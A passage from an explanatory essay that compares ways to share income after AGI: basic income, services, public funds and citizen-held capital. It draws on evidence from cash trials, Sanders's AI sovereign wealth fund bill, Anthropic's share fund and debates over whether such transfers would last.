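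Taxes can recover much of what a universal payment gives to people who don't need it. Suppose every adult gets $12,000 and pays 30 percent tax on earnings. Someone who earns nothing is $12,000 better off, someone who earns $20,000 is $6,000 better off, someone who earns $40,000 breaks even, and someone who earns $100,000 pays a net $18,000. A negative income tax produces the same result by sending or collecting only the net amount. Far less money passes through the treasury, but the state has to know each person's current earnings, so someone who has just lost a job may have to wait for the payment. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated method to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax policies, and recommends a negative income tax as the anchor of a phased strategy.

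Payments could also be tied to people's old wages, as unemployment insurance is. Anthropic would let benefits that last for years move towards a common floor, because the link to past earnings becomes harder to defend over time. By the logarithmic rule, a floor is the better use of the money, though it would still leave a former lawyer far short of full compensation.

### Cash, services, shares or a public fund

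*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income, leaving aside how much the state collects. Philanthropy ranks lowest, because owners give what they like and everyone else controls nothing. With a basic income, citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder, and it collects dividends even if a firm moves abroad. With basic capital, citizens vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves. The scale leaves out basic services because they concern what people consume, not who owns the capital.

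| Scheme | Cost of $12,000 a year per adult | Targeting | Freedom of choice | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 10% of today's output every year | Same for all, with taxes taking some back | High | Through elections only |
| Basic services | Less if the state can supply them more cheaply | Most goes to people who use the services | Low | Through elections only |
| Sovereign wealth fund | About $81 trillion in assets | Same for all | High for the dividend, none for the assets | State votes the shares |
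| Basic capital | About $81 trillion in assets | Same at first, then depends on luck and skill | High if people may sell | Citizens vote the shares |

The $81 trillion figure is based on a fund that pays out 4 percent of its value a year, which requires $300,000 per adult. The total is about two and a half years of American output. The state could buy the assets slowly or take them from their owners, but it could not pay for them from a normal budget.

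A fund would need a smaller share of the country's wealth if capital earned most of the income. In the techno-optimist case, owners receive 77 percent of output, so a fund that owned 7 percent of all capital would earn enough to cover workers' shortfall of 5.3 percent of output. But if capital returned 15 percent a year and the economy grew by 10 percent, the fund would have to reinvest two-thirds of its income to keep pace with the economy. To cover the shortfall with the remaining third, it would need to own about a fifth of the country's capital.

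The case for providing services instead of cash is strongest where supply is limited. If every tenant in a crowded city receives another $1,000 a month, landlords can take much of it in higher rent, whereas people given free flats don't face those increases. The drawback is that the state decides where people live and what they eat. Even Norway and Sweden, which Trammell and Ho use as their models, leave food and most housing to the market.

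Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash, even though people could use cash to buy shares. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership may protect everyone, including those who would not have bought shares, from a few owners with too much power. And the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, especially in private companies that only large investors can buy into.

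Russia tried basic capital in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into investment funds that failed, and a small number of owners soon held much of Russian industry. Trammell and Ho note that a state could restrict sales of basic capital. It could also stop people from borrowing against future basic income, as American law does with Social Security. Both rules would reduce the freedom that makes these schemes attractive.

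At the far end of their scale, citizens own particular machines fitted with a kill switch, so they could shut down production as striking workers can. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but they include it to show how far control could go.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once a prominent supporter of basic income, has become less sure about cash payments. According to *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), an overview by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, he now favours giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. A share that people can sell is roughly a basic income that rises and falls with the price of computing. That price has been falling quickly, which would make the share a poor income to live on.

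The United States already has a modest form of basic capital, in which the government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7 percent annual return, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to pay roughly $135 a year. Anthropic would extend these accounts to all Americans. They can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company concedes that they grow too slowly to compensate anyone who permanently loses a job in the near future.

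### What cash trials have found

Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots run by American cities and charities in the past decade. One of the most informative is the trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund. Starting in late 2020, it paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, while a randomly chosen comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were aged 21 to 40, and had low or moderate incomes. The larger payment raised the average recipient household's income by about 40 percent.

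In 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, each recipient's income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, so about 12 cents of each dollar paid replaced lost earnings. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients did not find better jobs, though supporters had hoped the money would give them time to do so.

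Recipients' measured spending rose by about $310 a month, with the largest parts going to food, rent and transport, and they gave more to friends and relatives. They also acquired more assets but took on about as much new debt, so their net worth hardly changed. The added spending and about $125 in lost earnings account for less than half of the $1,000 payment, so the surveys probably missed some of the spending.

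The health results disappointed many supporters. In the first year, stress fell and recipients had more reliable access to food, but those gains faded. Sarah Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, even in blood tests, and could rule out all but very small effects. Recipients used more hospital and dental care. Three years may be too short for money to change the health of people in their twenties and thirties, but the result makes it hard to argue that cash alone would undo the damage that Sullivan and von Wachter found among displaced men.

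A German trial had different results. A little over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. In findings released in 2025, Sandra Bohmann, Maximilian Kasy and colleagues reported no fall in the share with jobs and only a small shift towards part-time work, which could have been chance. Recipients also said they were more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed an effect on hours as small as the American one.

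Children's outcomes have been similarly discouraging in the United States. Baby's First Years gave poor mothers $333 a month from their child's birth, and in 2025 its researchers reported that the children were doing no better in language or behaviour at age four than children whose mothers received $20 a month. Results from poorer countries are more favourable. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, describes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes, which found clear benefits for ten of thirteen outcomes, including food, income, school enrolment, psychological wellbeing and the amount people worked, which rose. Cash can create work where people lack the money to buy a cow or stock a shop.

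Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer than any trial and goes to nearly everyone. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, and an increase of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time. They think some people worked less, but that residents' spending of the dividend led local shops and services to hire. The payment is too small to live on, so the results can't be used to predict how people would respond to one that covered their living costs.

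### What the trials can't show

A temporary payment gives people little reason to leave a job they will need afterwards. The OpenResearch payments totaled $36,000, whereas $12,000 a year for 35 years is worth about $258,000 today at a 3 percent discount rate. If Americans responded to that larger sum as the Swedish lottery winners did to their prizes, a permanent payment would cut earnings by about $2,600 a year, compared with $1,500 under the OpenResearch payments.

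Trials also get their money from outside. OpenResearch's payments cost $36 million over three years, and its participants paid no extra tax to fund them. A national scheme on the same terms would cost $3.2 trillion a year. Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández (2024) modelled a permanent basic income funded by higher taxes in *Universal Basic Income* and found that later generations would be worse off, partly because people would save less and invest less in skills.

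Money from outside a place also stimulates its economy more than money taxed from the same place would. In rural Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied cash grants worth more than 15 percent of the local economy. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, with hardly any inflation, and neighbours who got no grant benefited too. But the money came from donors abroad. If the Kenyan government had taxed the same villages to pay for the grants, much of the extra spending would have disappeared.

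These problems matter most while the economy still needs people to work. If machines did nearly everything, people working less would barely reduce the country's output, and lower saving would matter more than shorter hours. The trials also provide little evidence about people who have to live on a payment and expect to do so permanently, because most participants had jobs and used the payment to supplement their wages. A scheme that began in March 2026 comes slightly closer to those conditions. It pays Americans who lost jobs to AI about $1,000 a month for a year and provides training and help with job search, but its recipients still expect to find work.

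### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund out of shares in AI companies. Each company with AI sales above $200 million a year would hand over half its stock as a one-time tax, and a company with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a yearly payout of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. The payout would total $350 billion a year, or about 1.1 percent of output. The money could also go to housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

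The bill bars the fund from selling its shares, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the bill does not explain where the 5 percent would come from. Many AI companies reinvest everything they earn. If dividends averaged 1 percent of the shares' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The rest would have to come from borrowing or from forcing companies to pay out more.

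Axios also worries that the tax would reduce the retirement savings of the people it is meant to help. Someone with $30,000 in AI shares would lose $15,000 at once and need about 15 years of payments to get it back, while someone with none would gain from the first year. Because the richest tenth own most shares, most Americans would come out ahead. The larger risk is to future investment, because investors in new companies would expect another such tax. The government would also get half of any shares a company issued later, which would roughly double the dilution of existing owners whenever the company raised money.

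The shares would carry votes, which a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use to block decisions that hurt the public. The commission would have a conflict of interest, because the fund it managed would earn more when companies replaced workers profitably. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the loss and the government would not. This is misleading, because the public would own half the shares and bear half the loss, though the treasury would not have paid for its shares.

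Axios reported in June that the White House was considering similar stakes on a smaller scale. Democrats have since won control of Congress, according to *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced, and the president could still veto it.

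Anthropic announced a voluntary version in October. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. If each step builds on the last, the commitment could reach 13 percent once the company's value had grown a little more than fivefold. The fund might make large donations or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic names the instability AI may cause for workers as one problem it could address. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

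For each trillion dollars the company is worth, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion and could pay out about $2 billion a year. That is around $7 for every American adult, or $800 for each of the 2.5 million who lose their jobs in a typical recent year. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the public would own none of it and could not demand anything from it. On Trammell and Ho's scale, this is philanthropy. One company can't redistribute a whole country's income, so it may be more useful to compare the fund with the taxes the company would otherwise pay.

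Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay that shares its title with the DeepMind research paper. They judge each policy by how much agency and democratic power it gives people, whether it improves their welfare and resilience, how well it would work under different futures, and whether governments could implement it. The Sanders bill would probably do well on democratic power and badly on practicality, while an ordinary basic income would probably do the opposite. Policymakers who considered only money and ease of administration would favour the basic income, which is also the easiest of these schemes for a later government to cut.

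### Whether the sharing would last

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect schools and roads because they don't need a skilled, tax-paying population. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies that live on AI would lose their reason to invest in people. Workers can now strike, their taxes fund the state, and rulers need them as soldiers and officials. If machines could replace them in all these roles, people who depended on transfers would have no way to make a government keep paying. *Forging a new AGI social contract* similarly argues that citizens have given the state their labour and taxes in return for security, and that AGI would undermine that exchange.

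Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could organise. If those conditions disappeared, democracy and the welfare state might eventually disappear too.

Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, disputes this in The Argument. He points out that rich countries already support large numbers of people who do not work. Fewer than half of Americans have a job at any given time, and voters have not abandoned the rest, who include children, students, pensioners, disabled people and carers.

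Many of these people live partly on a relative's wages, so their numbers overstate how much the state supports people who can't work. Pensioners are better evidence. They can't go on strike, and they pay little tax on earnings, yet in most rich countries they receive the largest transfers. This suggests that votes can protect a group that has no economic leverage. But pensioners paid for their benefits while they worked, and nearly every taxpayer expects to be old one day, whereas data centre owners have no similar reason to expect to become displaced workers.

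Poor American families have had much less protection. Congress tightened the rules for cash assistance in 1996, when the programme reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children. By 2020 it reached about 21. These parents could vote, but they were a minority, and many voters thought they should be working. Displaced workers would be in a stronger position if they were the majority and clearly could not find work. They would be most at risk early on, when perhaps a fifth of workers had lost their jobs and the rest still believed that anyone who tried could find one.

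Alaska's dividend shows that a universal payment can be cut even when nearly every voter receives it. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the fund that pays for the dividend, but not the dividend itself. Legislators have set the amount each year since then, weighing it against schools and other spending. Even so, the dividend has survived for more than forty years, and no government has raided the fund.

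Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Today, a rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, partly because it would punish them too if they didn't. The same mechanism could keep wealthy owners paying for transfers after AGI. They acknowledge that people might want a stronger guarantee than the good behaviour of the wealthy. Voluntary giving could collapse after one quarrel among the owners, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

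The disagreement is about whether democratic institutions can outlast the economic conditions in which they developed. Norway is an encouraging case because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. But its government still depends on people to staff the police, the army and the tax office. No country has yet shown whether elections constrain a government that doesn't need people for these jobs, and a majority of voters would have little power if officials could ignore the result.

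If the pessimists might be right, owning shares is safer than relying on a promised payment. A government can cut a basic income in a single budget, but to cut basic capital it would have to seize shares from millions of named owners. Individual shares are not completely secure, since a government could tax them heavily, managers could dilute them by issuing new shares to themselves, and owners could sell them. A constitutional rule like Alaska's would protect a public fund's assets, but it would have to cover the payments as well. People could demand any of these protections more easily while employers still needed their labor, and broad share ownership would do little harm if AGI never arrived.

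### Countries that own little of the technology

Sanders justifies his bill by saying AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". By that argument, the dividend should go to everyone, including the Kenyans and Filipinos whose writing helped train the models, but the bill would pay only Americans. A displaced call-centre worker in Manila would receive nothing and have no vote over the American companies that replaced her.

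Many governments lack a way to deliver help. Anthropic says that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, and recommends that countries start building the identity and payment systems a larger programme would need.

The Marshall Islands introduced the first national basic income in 2025, according to 凤凰网. Each resident receives about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance, partly as compensation for nuclear tests there. This is one of the few existing cases of a rich country funding an income for everyone in a poorer one, and it depends on a treaty and a history particular to those two countries. In South Korea, former presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom proposed paying citizens a dividend from the extra tax revenue of the AI boom. South Korea can tax the boom because it makes many of the memory chips that AI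 uses.

A country without such an industry could still buy foreign shares. Because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company operates, a sovereign wealth fund is one of the few schemes that could bring income back to a country that had lost it to AI suppliers through fees. Finding the money would be difficult. Suppose a country produces $2,000 per person a year and puts 2 percent of that, or $40 each, into a fund every year. At a return of 7 percent a year, the fund would be worth about $1,640 per person after 20 years and could pay each of them $66 a year. To build the fund, the poorest countries would also have to give up spending on schools and clinics now.

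Transfers from rich countries could do more, at a small cost compared with the other sums discussed here. One percent of American output is $320 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. But rich countries give only about 0.3 percent of their income in foreign aid, less than half of the 0.7 percent that the United Nations has asked for since 1970. If payments to pensioners, poor families and Alaskans depend on the recipients' votes, transfers abroad are much less secure, because people abroad can't vote in the countries that pay.
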